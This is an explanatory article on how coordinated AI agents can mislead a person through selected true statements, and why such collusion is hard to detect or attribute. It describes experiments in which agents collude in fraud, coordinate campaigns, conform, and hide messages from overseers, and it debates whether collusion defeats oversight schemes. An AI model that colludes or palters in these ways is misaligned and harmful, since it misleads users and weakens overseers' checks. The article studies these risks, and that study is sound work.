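# How coordinated AI agents can jointly mislead a person, and why the result is hard to attribute

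## What it means for several AI agents to mislead someone together

Several AI agents mislead a person together when each tells the person something accurate, but their statements together leave the person with a belief that is false or unsupported by the evidence. Psychologists have studied how people mislead one another with true statements, and economists and lawyers have studied how firms collude against their customers. Work on the combination of the two in AI systems is recent, and Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) present *Lying with Truths* as the first paper to formalise it.

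Suppose a woman asks five AI assistants from five different companies whether a food additive is harmful. Of twenty equally good studies of the additive, eight found harm and twelve did not. Each assistant accurately describes one study that found harm, and the woman concludes that the additive is harmful. Everything the assistants told her was true, but none of them mentioned the twelve studies that did not find harm.

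The five answers could match for several reasons. Someone may have given all five assistants the same instruction. The assistants may have learned from the same web pages, or each may have picked its study by chance. The woman sees the same five answers in every case.

### Agents, readers and collusion

Here, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act along the way, for example by searching, posting or sending messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when such systems interact, reserves the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed ones, but notes that the line between an "AI agent" and an "AI system" is not always clear. The five assistants in the example count as agents because they search for studies and select what to report. The reader is the person whose belief the agents want to influence, or an AI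 system that gathers information on a person's behalf. The target claim is what the coordinating agents want the reader to believe, which in the example is that the additive is harmful.

Coordination is any process that makes the agents' outputs fit together. It can come from the instructions of a common controller (one person or program that directs several agents which look separate), messages between the agents, learning from repeated interaction, or a common origin such as shared training data. The definition has to be this wide because agents can match their behaviour without exchanging messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains that two systems' decisions cannot become correlated without some flow of information. That information can come from a common cause as well as from a message.

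Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents or their controllers and harms someone outside the group, here the reader. Researchers disagree about the other requirements. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), which studies malicious agents on social media and in online shops, requires secrecy and a departure from the rules that the system's designer intended. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Cullen and colleagues start from an older list of three requirements: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a mutual benefit that harms others. They take the list from Foxabbott and colleagues, who had already dropped secrecy, because the harm is the same without it, and intention, because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have any. Rose and colleagues also drop the benefit to the agents, because it is unclear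 whether a language model has coherent preferences. They require instead that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, consider the action harmful, and that the agents communicate, either by exchanging messages or by observing one another's past actions. They describe agents that do neither as coordinating or cooperating, not colluding.

Secrecy is a poor criterion for the additive case, because the assistants make their statements openly. Requiring communication would also exclude too much, because agents can settle into behaviour that benefits them at the reader's expense without any agreement or message between them. This is called tacit collusion, while explicit collusion is coordinated through messages or central control.

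### Belief as a probability

Judging whether a set of true statements misleads requires a way to measure how far evidence should change a belief, and the usual tool is probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) represents a person's confidence in a claim as a number between 0 and 1, which an ideally rational person revises by a fixed rule when evidence arrives.

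The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With the vertical bar read as "given", the rule is:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

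*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, the Liverpool group's follow-up paper (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), uses the claim that an airport has closed as an illustration. The numbers here are invented. A reader gives the claim a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees an accurate post about long delays. If such posts appear on 90% of days when the airport closes and 30% of days when it stays open, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 9, and the probability rises to 25%. The post is true and relevant, but the airport is probably still open. An official closure notice would raise the probability much further. If one appears on 90% of closure days and, by mistake, on one open day in a thousand, the ratio is 900 and the probability rises from 10% to 99%.

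A reader who began at 50% would reach 75% from the delays alone, so the same true post can leave one reader doubtful and another fairly convinced, depending on what each believed beforehand.

Few people calculate this way, and language models don't literally do so either. Hu and colleagues offer the rule only as an approximation of how a model's belief changes. It is still a useful standard for comparison because it separates whether a statement is true from how strongly it supports a conclusion.

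### The two conditions

The January paper, which Hu and colleagues published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, places one condition on each statement and another on the result. The condition on each statement has the name Local Truth:

$$LT(e_i) = 1 \iff P(e_i \mid G^*) = 1$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th fragment of evidence, such as a post or a news article. $G^*$ is the true state of the world, which the paper represents as a diagram of events with arrows from real causes to their effects. $LT$ equals 1 when the fragment passes, and the double arrow means "exactly when". A fragment therefore passes exactly when it is certain to hold given $G^*$. An accurate report that one study found harm passes, regardless of what the other nineteen studies found.

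The condition on the result is the Global Lie:

$$P(H_r \mid \mathcal{E}) < P(H_f \mid \mathcal{E}) \iff GL(\mathcal{E}, H_f) = 1$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the whole set of fragments, $H_f$ is the fabricated hypothesis, and $H_r$ is the real one. Each $P$ is the reader's degree of belief after seeing the set. $GL$ is 1 when the reader finds $H_f$ more probable than $H_r$. If the additive is harmless, $H_f$ is "the additive is harmful", $H_r$ is "the additive is harmless", and $\mathcal{E}$ is the five reports.

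The Global Lie condition is easier to meet than its name suggests. With only two possible hypotheses, it holds as soon as the reader gives the false one more than 50%. With more than two, it can hold at a lower probability. A reader who gives the false explanation 30%, the true one 25%, and the rest to others meets the condition without believing any of them. The paper describes evidence that steers the reader, but the formula doesn't measure steering because it compares beliefs only after the evidence has arrived. A woman who was sure of the harm before she asked anyone would satisfy it, even though the assistants had changed nothing.

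It doesn't specify the number of agents either, so a single assistant could satisfy both conditions. Hu and colleagues address coordination in a separate definition, which counts as a colluder any agent that maximises belief in the fabricated hypothesis. They distinguish explicit colluders, which pursue the deception on purpose, from implicit colluders, which have accepted the false conclusion and pass it on sincerely. The second use stretches the word, because under the definition of collusion given earlier, an agent that sincerely repeats a false conclusion has itself been misled and is not colluding, even though it passes the conclusion on to others.

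In the follow-up paper Hu and colleagues changed the condition on the result:

$$E \not\models h^*, \qquad a = 1$$

$E$ is now the selected evidence and $h^*$ the target claim, and the crossed-out symbol means that the evidence does not establish the claim. The marker $a$ equals 1 when the reader endorses the claim anyway. The claim no longer has to be false, so the definition can cover rumours that nobody has confirmed or refuted. It also covers the additive example, because five selected reports do not establish harm and the woman's belief is therefore unsupported whether or not the additive is harmful. The new condition is easier to observe, because an experimenter can ask the reader for a verdict instead of estimating a hidden probability. Prior belief remains a problem, because acceptance includes beliefs that the reader already held and now attributes to the feed.

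Both papers tested language models that read a simulated social-media feed on a user's behalf. No known published experiment has tested the full scenario on people, with several agents deliberately coordinating and making only true statements.

### Four similar cases

The scenario is easy to confuse with more familiar ones in which one assistant makes a false statement, for example by inventing a twenty-first study or reporting that all twenty found harm. In those cases Local Truth fails, and anyone who looks up the studies can show that the statement is false.

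A single assistant could also describe five of the studies that found harm and leave out the twelve that did not. This is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The woman would read the same sentences that five assistants might have given her. But the whole selection would be in one answer, which a critic could compare with the literature, and she would know she had consulted one source. If the selection were split among five assistants, each answer would just seem brief.

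Networks of bots that repeat a falsehood involve several agents, often with a common controller. In one of the settings of *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, malicious agents push false or misleading content about politics or public health by coordinating their posts, boosting engagement and timing their activity. If the content is false, a fact-check of one post discredits every copy of it. But a fact-checker would find nothing to correct if the content is true but misleading, as in the scenario of the five assistants.

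Collusion is hardest to distinguish from honest agents making the same mistakes, because language models agree in their mistakes far more often than chance would produce. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but models did not need to share a company to err alike. After controlling for company, pairs of more accurate models still shared more of their errors.

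*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three competing companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. Some answers may have leaked into the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 with the suspect questions removed.

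The models in both studies produced these results without any arrangement between them. Both studies measured wrong answers, however, while the five assistants give correct answers about a lopsided choice of studies, and models might agree more or less closely in what they select than in what they get wrong. Even so, matching answers from five companies' assistants are weak evidence that anyone arranged the match. Agents that err alike because they share training data do coordinate in the wide sense, through their common origin, but they do not collude, since the match serves nobody at the woman's expense. She is no better off for that, and if she counts the five answers as five separate confirmations, she commits correlation neglect, the mistake of treating reports that share a source as independent.

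### Coordination, cause and responsibility

An investigator looking into the woman's case would have to find out whether the agents coordinated, which of them caused her belief, and who is answerable for it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If a common controller had instructed all five assistants, but the woman had made up her mind a week earlier after a television programme, the agents would have coordinated, and probably colluded, without affecting her belief. If each assistant had instead picked its study at random, and all five happened to pick one that found harm, their answers would have caused her belief without any coordination.

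It can be hard to tell whether agents are colluding at all, let alone whether the collusion is tacit or explicit. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points to communication in non-human channels, which may hide collusion.

Causation is hard to establish for a different reason. Lawyers use the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without one party's contribution. Rose and colleagues wanted their definition of collusion to include a similar requirement, that the agent would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. They dropped it for practical purposes, because testing it means rerunning events with one element removed, which an investigator often cannot do. They used correlation between communication and harmful action instead. Their test concerns what influenced the agents, whereas the woman's case also depends on what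 influenced the reader, but the obstacle is the same because nobody can rerun her afternoon without the third assistant.

Who is answerable depends partly on intent, and existing ideas about intent fit AI agents badly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that AI systems may collude without explicit malicious intent, which makes attribution difficult. Attribution means establishing which agents, and which people behind them, brought about a belief, and whether they meant to. An agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, may not have intended the collusion either. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, pricing and trading systems can learn to collude against their developers' intentions because collusion is profitable. The same survey adds that existing legislation may not cover some forms of AI collusion. So an investigator could establish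 that the five assistants colluded and that their answers changed the woman's mind, and still find no one legally responsible.

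## How AI agents come to coordinate

AI agents can come to coordinate through a common controller, messages, repeated interaction or a common origin. How to break up the coordination depends on which of these produced it. For example, shutting down a controller ends a directed campaign, but it does not stop five assistants that coordinate because they all happened to find the same web page.

### A common controller

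The simplest way to coordinate agents is to command them directly. In the additive example, an operator could give each of the five assistants one of the eight studies that found harm and tell it to describe that study accurately. The assistants would not need to know about one another, because only the operator has to know the whole plan. They also would not need their own reason to take part. The coordination lasts as long as they follow their instructions.

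*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy article published in *Science* in 2026, describes the most ambitious form of coordination. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Earlier botnets mostly repeated the same material on a fixed schedule, and detectors looked for accounts whose activity was too similar to be independent. Agents that each write their own posts remove much of that similarity. Under this definition, a swarm's agents need not post anything false.

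Schroeder and colleagues say that one adversary could run thousands of such personas. They expect the distinction between command and self-organisation to blur, because agents may adapt to their surroundings by themselves and synchronise with a central program only occasionally. They present the harms as conditional. In their main historical example, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that AI can lift the limits of cost and pace that held back human operators. They may well be right, but posting more and faster would not necessarily have persuaded anyone.

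In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much direction AI agents need to coordinate. They filled a simulated social network with 50 language-model agents. Ten were campaigners, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, with profiles taken from real Twitter accounts active around the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it.

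The experiment had three conditions, and each ran three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met in a private channel every five rounds to review their results and propose strategies. A separate program combined these strategies into a ranked list for all the campaigners to follow.

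| Measure | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Goal, teammates and group planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (ordinary agents: 0.61 to 0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaigners re-shared (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts that carried the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
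| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that a list of teammates did nearly as much as group planning, which is true of how closely the campaigners supported one another. Planning seems to have extended their reach a little further, but with only three runs per condition, the hashtag figures are too noisy to rank the conditions confidently. A shared instruction produced much of the coordination by itself. In the goal-only condition, campaigners did not know their teammates but still sent them 82% of their re-shares, probably because the secret hashtag identified them. Their posts were also far more alike than those of ordinary users.

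The paper calls the coordination emergent. This fairly describes the tactics, since nobody told the agents to re-share one another's posts, but the experimenters set the goal. The results concern a directed group and its effect on AI users. They don't measure belief because, as Orlando and colleagues point out, an agent can use a hashtag without endorsing the campaign. The experimenters also did not restrict the campaigners to true statements.

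### Messages between the agents

With a private channel, the five assistants could divide the studies so that no two described the same one, and change the division if the woman asked a sceptical question. An operator who wrote the instructions in advance might not have foreseen her question. Messages alone don't keep the agents coordinated, because an agent can agree to a plan and then ignore it. The agents also need a common aim, or some way to notice and penalise a defector.

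Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much a private channel adds. Their paper, *When AI Agents Collude Online*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The researchers simulated a social platform with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all language-model agents. The fraudsters began with posts from a set covering 28 types of fraud, from fake investments to fake charities. They could post, comment and like in public, then move a target into a private chat and ask for money. Their instructions were to earn as much as possible, but they could decide how to do this and whether to work together.

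In the central comparison, the model DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters and Qwen-2.5-32B the users. The researchers changed only whether the fraudsters had a private channel for sharing information and planning. With the channel, the fraudsters defrauded 41.0% of the users and succeeded in 60.2% of their private conversations with them. Without it, they defrauded 17.0% of the users and succeeded in 35.0% of the conversations. Even without the channel, the fraudsters had the same goal and, in the general design, could recognise their accomplices' posts. The comparison therefore shows what private messages add to a group that already has a common purpose, and the 17.0% should not be read as the rate for unconnected fraudsters.

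Persuasive skill explains only part of the harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won over its target in 64.0% of private conversations, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, but it defrauded 17% of users, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-R1. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the public activity of DeepSeek-R1's agents, which commented heavily and made one another's posts more visible. Of the victims these agents contacted, 41% heard from at least two of them, compared with 6% for the weaker DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 also differ in general ability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of teamwork.

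The ability of the model playing the users mattered a great deal. With DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster, 11% of users lost money when Qwen-2.5-32B played them, 4% when a larger Qwen model did and 1% when DeepSeek-V3 did. The results are noisy. With the same models and the same numbers of agents, the share of victims ranged from 11% to 18% in different parts of the paper. The gap between 17% and 41% is larger than this variation, but it comes from one pairing of models, and all the models are now more than a year old.

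The frauds relied on false offers and their victims were AI systems, so the study is evidence about coordination, not about misleading people with true statements. In a real attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised, although they were not trying to change a reader's belief. Agents can also conceal the exchange itself, and Ren and colleagues cite 2024 work by Motwani and others on agents that hide messages from their overseers.

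### Collusion learned from repeated interaction

Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement, provided that each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 for a single week, after which its rival cuts its price too and both earn 4 a week from then on. Let $\delta$ be the value that a seller places on next week's profit relative to this week's, so that $\delta = 0.9$ means that 10 next week is worth 9 now. Keeping the price high is the better choice when

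$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 16 + \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the value of earning 10 every week for ever. The right side is the value of earning 16 for one week and 4 every week after that. The condition holds when $\delta$ is at least one half, so a seller that cares even moderately about the future does better not to undercut. Neither seller has to carry out the threat for it to work, so an observer sees only two steady high prices.

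Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can discover this arrangement by trial and error. Each program set a price, observed its profit and gradually came to choose the prices that had earned it the most, given what both programs had charged the period before. The programs could not send messages and were not told to collude, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. The economists then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back over the next several periods. The program that deviated usually earned less overall than if it had left its price alone. This response was stronger evidence of collusion than the high prices, which could also have come from programs that had failed to learn how to compete.

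Those programs needed very many rounds in a stable market before they settled, so some critics doubted that the effect would occur among real sellers. Language models may need fewer rounds. In a 2024 paper, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers. Each agent saw the recent price history and could leave written notes for its later self. The agents soon reached prices above the competitive level. Their instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes in the wording affected how high the prices went. Agents that set higher prices expressed more concern in their notes about starting a price war.

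An empty message log does not rule out collusion, and this lesson from the research applies directly to investigations of misleading statements. The rest of the mechanism transfers less well. Prices are public, so a rival sees a cut at once, but the woman's five assistants cannot see one another's answers. None of them would notice if another mentioned the twelve studies that found no harm, and none would have an obvious way to punish it. It is also unclear what they would gain, because an assistant's developer earns nothing in particular when a customer believes that an additive is harmful.

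A social platform is closer to a market. Posts are public, the same accounts interact repeatedly, and a group could punish a member that posted the inconvenient studies by no longer re-sharing its posts. But if alarming posts get each account more attention, the accounts would all choose the alarming studies even without a threat of punishment. To show that they had learned to collude, someone would have to make one account deviate and watch how the others responded, as the economists did with the price cut. No published experiment appears to have done this with statements instead of prices.

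### Shared models, data and search results

Agents can also give matching answers because they draw on the same sources. Assistants built on one model tend to select and phrase things alike, and assistants from different companies may have learned from many of the same pages or may query the same search engine. This coordination lasts as long as the common source does. It needs no instruction, promise or threat, and no agent can defect because the agents never made an agreement.

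The shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured are strong evidence that models resemble one another, at least in their mistakes. Search results could also make their answers alike, and more quickly. If the first page a search returns describes three of the studies that found harm, five assistants that read it may all base their reports on those three. Similar answers are therefore a common source of false alarms for anyone looking for collusion.

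However, someone can also create the common source on purpose. Schroeder and colleagues describe a strategy called LLM grooming, in which an operator floods the web with material so that language models learn from it when they are next trained. Their example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI companies. The network's design is evidence of its operators' intent, but it doesn't show how much the network has changed any model's answers.

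Grooming lets an operator coordinate assistants that belong to other people. A company that wanted the additive off the market could publish hundreds of accurate summaries of the eight studies that found harm and none of the twelve that did not. Five honest assistants might then find the eight far more easily than the other twelve. The company would have misled the woman without any collusion among the assistants.

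### Agents that follow the majority

Agents that see one another's answers can converge even without planning to agree or gaining anything by it. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024, later published in *Science Advances*) describes an experiment in which agents chose between two options, neither better than the other. Each agent started with one of the two at random. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it the current choice of every other agent and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

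For nearly every model, one formula described the probability $P$ that an agent would choose the first option:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

Here $m$ is the first option's lead, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. If 60% of the agents favour the first option and 40% the second, $m$ is 0.2. An agent with $\beta = 3$ then chooses the first option 77% of the time, so the lead tends to grow. An agent with $\beta = 0.5$ chooses it only 55% of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. At the boundary, $\beta = 1$, a small lead stays roughly the same size.

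For most of the models, the majority force weakened as the group grew. Full agreement became unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest group tested. These are old models, and more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports that De Marzo sees the result as a basic ingredient of coordination, not as proof that agents can work together on complex tasks.

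Researchers disagree about the reason for the size limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to a failure of perception, in which a model shown a very long list of opinions can't detect a 52% majority but can easily detect a 75% one. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference in simple counting tasks as the lists grew longer, and they linked the size limit to the social setting of the prompt. If perception is the obstacle, a platform that displays a running count of likes or votes would remove it.

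Arbitrary choices are an easy case, since an agent loses nothing by following the crowd. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on social and environmental policy, where the models often lean to one side. It replaced $m$ in the formula with $m + h$, where $h$ is the model's own leaning. When $\beta$ is large and $h$ is small, a group can get stuck on a side it would not otherwise have chosen. This was possible for more than 60% of the pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. On one pair, "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification", groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split moved to the first option, while groups in which 90% started on the second almost always stayed there.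 On "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", every group moved to renewable energy, whatever its starting split.

The researchers then added agents that never changed their answer, and later removed them. In the gender example, 35 such agents switched a group of 50 to the other answer, and the group kept that answer after the 35 were removed. In the energy example, even 225 failed to switch the group. The paper's abstract refers to "small numbers of adversarial agents", but 35 is not a small number against 50. The persistence is more troubling, because an investigator who arrived after the 35 had left would find 50 agents in sincere agreement and no sign of what had changed their answer.

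Following the majority can also help. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied over 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their answers. Discussion made the groups more accurate on mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. Political statements had no correct answer, so no agents had that influence, and opinions often drifted toward the political right. The additive question falls between these cases, because it has a correct answer but an agent can't establish it by proof. If every agent has seen only the studies that found harm, none of them will have the correct answer.

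Some of the conformity measured in experiments comes from the prompt. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that 55% to 65% of agents conformed in groups of 10 to 40, but the instructions had told the dissenters to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Newer experiments take more care to establish what the model would have answered alone. Many of them are based on Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. Asch's subjects could see which line was right, so a wrong answer pointed to social pressure. A language model may be bad at the task, as *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) notes, so experimenters must first measure its accuracy without pressure. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and separates answers the model already gives alone from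 answers it never gives alone. Only a shift towards the second kind is clear evidence that the other agents changed its answer, since two agents with the same tendencies would agree on the first kind anyway.

### Whether collusion survives in a large and varied group

None of these routes requires a skill specific to deception. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which proposed research on helping AI systems and people cooperate, Dafoe and colleagues argued that agents that can understand one another, communicate and make credible commitments are better at solving common problems, and also better at cooperating against outsiders. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues list three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail: they can fail to coordinate on a goal they all share, fight when they could have compromised, or collude. Collusion differs from the other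 two because the agents cooperate successfully, in a situation where people wanted them to compete or check one another.

People have long disagreed about whether better cooperators will collude in practice. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single mind with its own goals. He argues that people can safely use even superintelligent question-answering systems because they can readily prevent those systems from colluding. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument, which has four premises.

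Drexler argues that AI systems with different abilities, knowledge and circumstances find it harder to settle on a joint deception, because each has to predict what the others know and how they will behave. But systems sold under different brand names share errors, which shows that they are less diverse than they appear. Choosing five suppliers may therefore not provide enough diversity, though a designer could still create some by giving each system different information.

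Drexler's next premise is that an auditor, a competitor or a red team (a group whose task is to find faults) succeeds by exposing the other systems. Critics answer that two systems with different goals may still both prefer a deal that harms people to exposing each other. Only systems with exactly opposite goals have nothing to trade, and present training methods offer no reliable way to build them. Drexler's defenders can reply that they don't need exact opposites, since an auditor that is rewarded enough for exposing a deception will expose it, whatever it might have gained from a deal. This reply depends on how reliably training makes a system pursue the rewards its designers intended, which is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

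Drexler also argues that larger numbers can make collusion harder. If one honest member can expose a deception, each added member is another who might do so. The experiments on majority-following partly support this. For most models, agreement weakened in larger groups, but the most capable models stayed in agreement even in groups of 1,000 agents. Those agents had nothing to gain from dissent, though, whereas the agents Drexler describes would. Larger numbers also help only if the agents act independently. A thousand copies of one model, given the same incentive and information, will probably all make the same choice.

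The last premise is that these conditions are easy to arrange and developers have practical reasons to arrange them anyway, such as the usefulness of specialised systems and independent checks. This is plausible for a company that assembles its own group of systems. According to one reply, the premise holds for large, carefully designed groups but not for two systems in an unconstrained debate, where collusion becomes more likely as the systems become more capable.

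The most general objection, which applies to all four premises, is that twenty systems far more intelligent than any person will find a way to cooperate if they would all do better by it, perhaps by working out how the others reason, without exchanging messages. Drexler says his argument doesn't assume any limit on intelligence. He thinks that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a proof, and that pointing to how intelligent the systems would be doesn't provide one. His critics think the burden of proof lies with whoever relies on the systems. The experiments can't settle this because they used much weaker systems, which either had instructions to work together or had nothing to lose by agreeing.

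The argument also assumes a designer who chooses the group's members and their incentives, which an ordinary reader can rarely do. If the woman's five assistants come from competing companies, she has some of the protection that Drexler describes, since any one of them could expose the selection by mentioning the twelve other studies. She loses that protection if a common controller runs all five under different names, because no assistant then gains anything by mentioning the other studies.

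## How true statements produce a false belief

A single speaker can mislead a person with true statements. For example, an assistant might tell the woman about five of the eight studies that found harm and none of the twelve that did not.

### Selection, omission, ordering and implication

The assistant misleads her by selecting which true items to report. *Paltering*, a chapter on deception without lying (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009), gives the example of politicians who do the same by describing an extreme and unrepresentative case.

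Omission leaves out a fact that would change what a reported item means. Zeckhauser, who plays tournament bridge, notes that he could say he reached the finals of a world championship without adding that a sizeable share of the pairs do. In the additive case, an assistant could describe a study in which rats fell ill without mentioning that they ate a thousand times the human dose.

The order of statements can mislead even when nothing is left out. "She ate the biscuits and fell ill" reports the same two events as "she fell ill and ate the biscuits", but listeners usually take the order of telling as the order of events, and then suspect that the first caused the second. Language models can also respond differently to the same facts in a different order.

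A speaker can also let the listener draw a false conclusion that nobody has stated. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes a negotiator who expects the company's sales to be flat next year after ten years of growth. When the other side asks about next year, the negotiator replies that sales have grown consistently for the past ten years. The listener assumes that this answers the question and expects more growth.

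These methods overlap. The bridge player omits how many pairs reach the finals, and he also selects, because he doesn't mention the tournaments that went badly. In each case the listener makes a reasonable but wrong assumption about why the speaker said this and not something else.

### Paltering

Schauer and Zeckhauser define paltering by comparing it with lying. In a full lie, the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener ends up with a false belief. In a successful palter, the speaker also intends to deceive and the listener ends up with a false belief, but the words are not literally false. Rogers and colleagues use a narrower definition, "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression", which excludes staying silent while someone makes a mistake. Schauer and Zeckhauser include some silences, such as when a person who looks like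 a celebrity lets restaurant staff go on believing they are serving that celebrity.

An assistant that chooses five studies to alarm the woman is paltering under either definition. If it merely repeats the first five studies its search returned, it is not paltering, because it does not intend to deceive her, though she may end up believing the same thing.

In one experiment by Rogers and colleagues, paltering misled people about as well as lying did. Each of 80 students played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, so the instructions prompted the students to ask what the buyer planned to build. Every buyer planned a commercial development. Some admitted it, some lied and said they would build housing, and some paltered with replies such as "We have only ever developed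 residential property before."

Right after the negotiation, 92% of the sellers who heard the truth believed the buyer planned a commercial development, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The difference between the palter and the lie was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 80 people in three groups could easily miss a modest difference. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the buyer's real plans, and then their trust in the palterers and the liars fell sharply.

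A larger online experiment, with 98 pairs and ordinary participants on both sides, gave a similar result. The researchers told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly. Of the sellers facing a buyer told to palter, 83% wrongly expected housing, compared with 38% of those facing a buyer told to be honest. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway, which may have raised the second figure. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers, after learning the facts, rated it at 2.8.

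People also seem to prefer paltering to lying, even when it is less likely to work. In another of the experiments, participants imagined selling a car with a history of breakdowns and chose between the truth and one misleading answer. When the misleading answer was a lie with an 80% chance of making the sale, 55% chose it, compared with 71% when it was a palter with a 60% chance.

Francesca Gino, one of the authors, was later accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page that records who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors said she was involved only in a preliminary survey of executives, and the fourth did not know. If the three are right, the experiments described here do not depend on data she collected.

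Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that paltering does more harm in total than lying, because a false statement is easier to identify and punish. This is a conjecture, since they had no count of either, but they argue convincingly that a rule punishing only false statements gives a deceiver a reason to switch to true ones. The same could happen with an AI system whose developer penalises false statements and ignores misleading true ones.

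### How far five selected studies should move a reader

The additive example shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a study finds harm with probability 0.6 if the additive is harmful and 0.4 if it is not, and that the studies are independent. The woman starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the additive is harmful, or odds of 1 to 1.

A study that finds harm has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A study that finds none has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so it exactly cancels one that does. If she sees all twenty studies, eight of the twelve reassuring ones cancel the eight alarming ones, and four are left over:

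$$1.5^{8} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{12} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{4} \approx 0.1975$$

Odds of 0.1975 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.1975/1.1975, or about 16%, so the complete evidence should leave her fairly confident that the additive is harmless.

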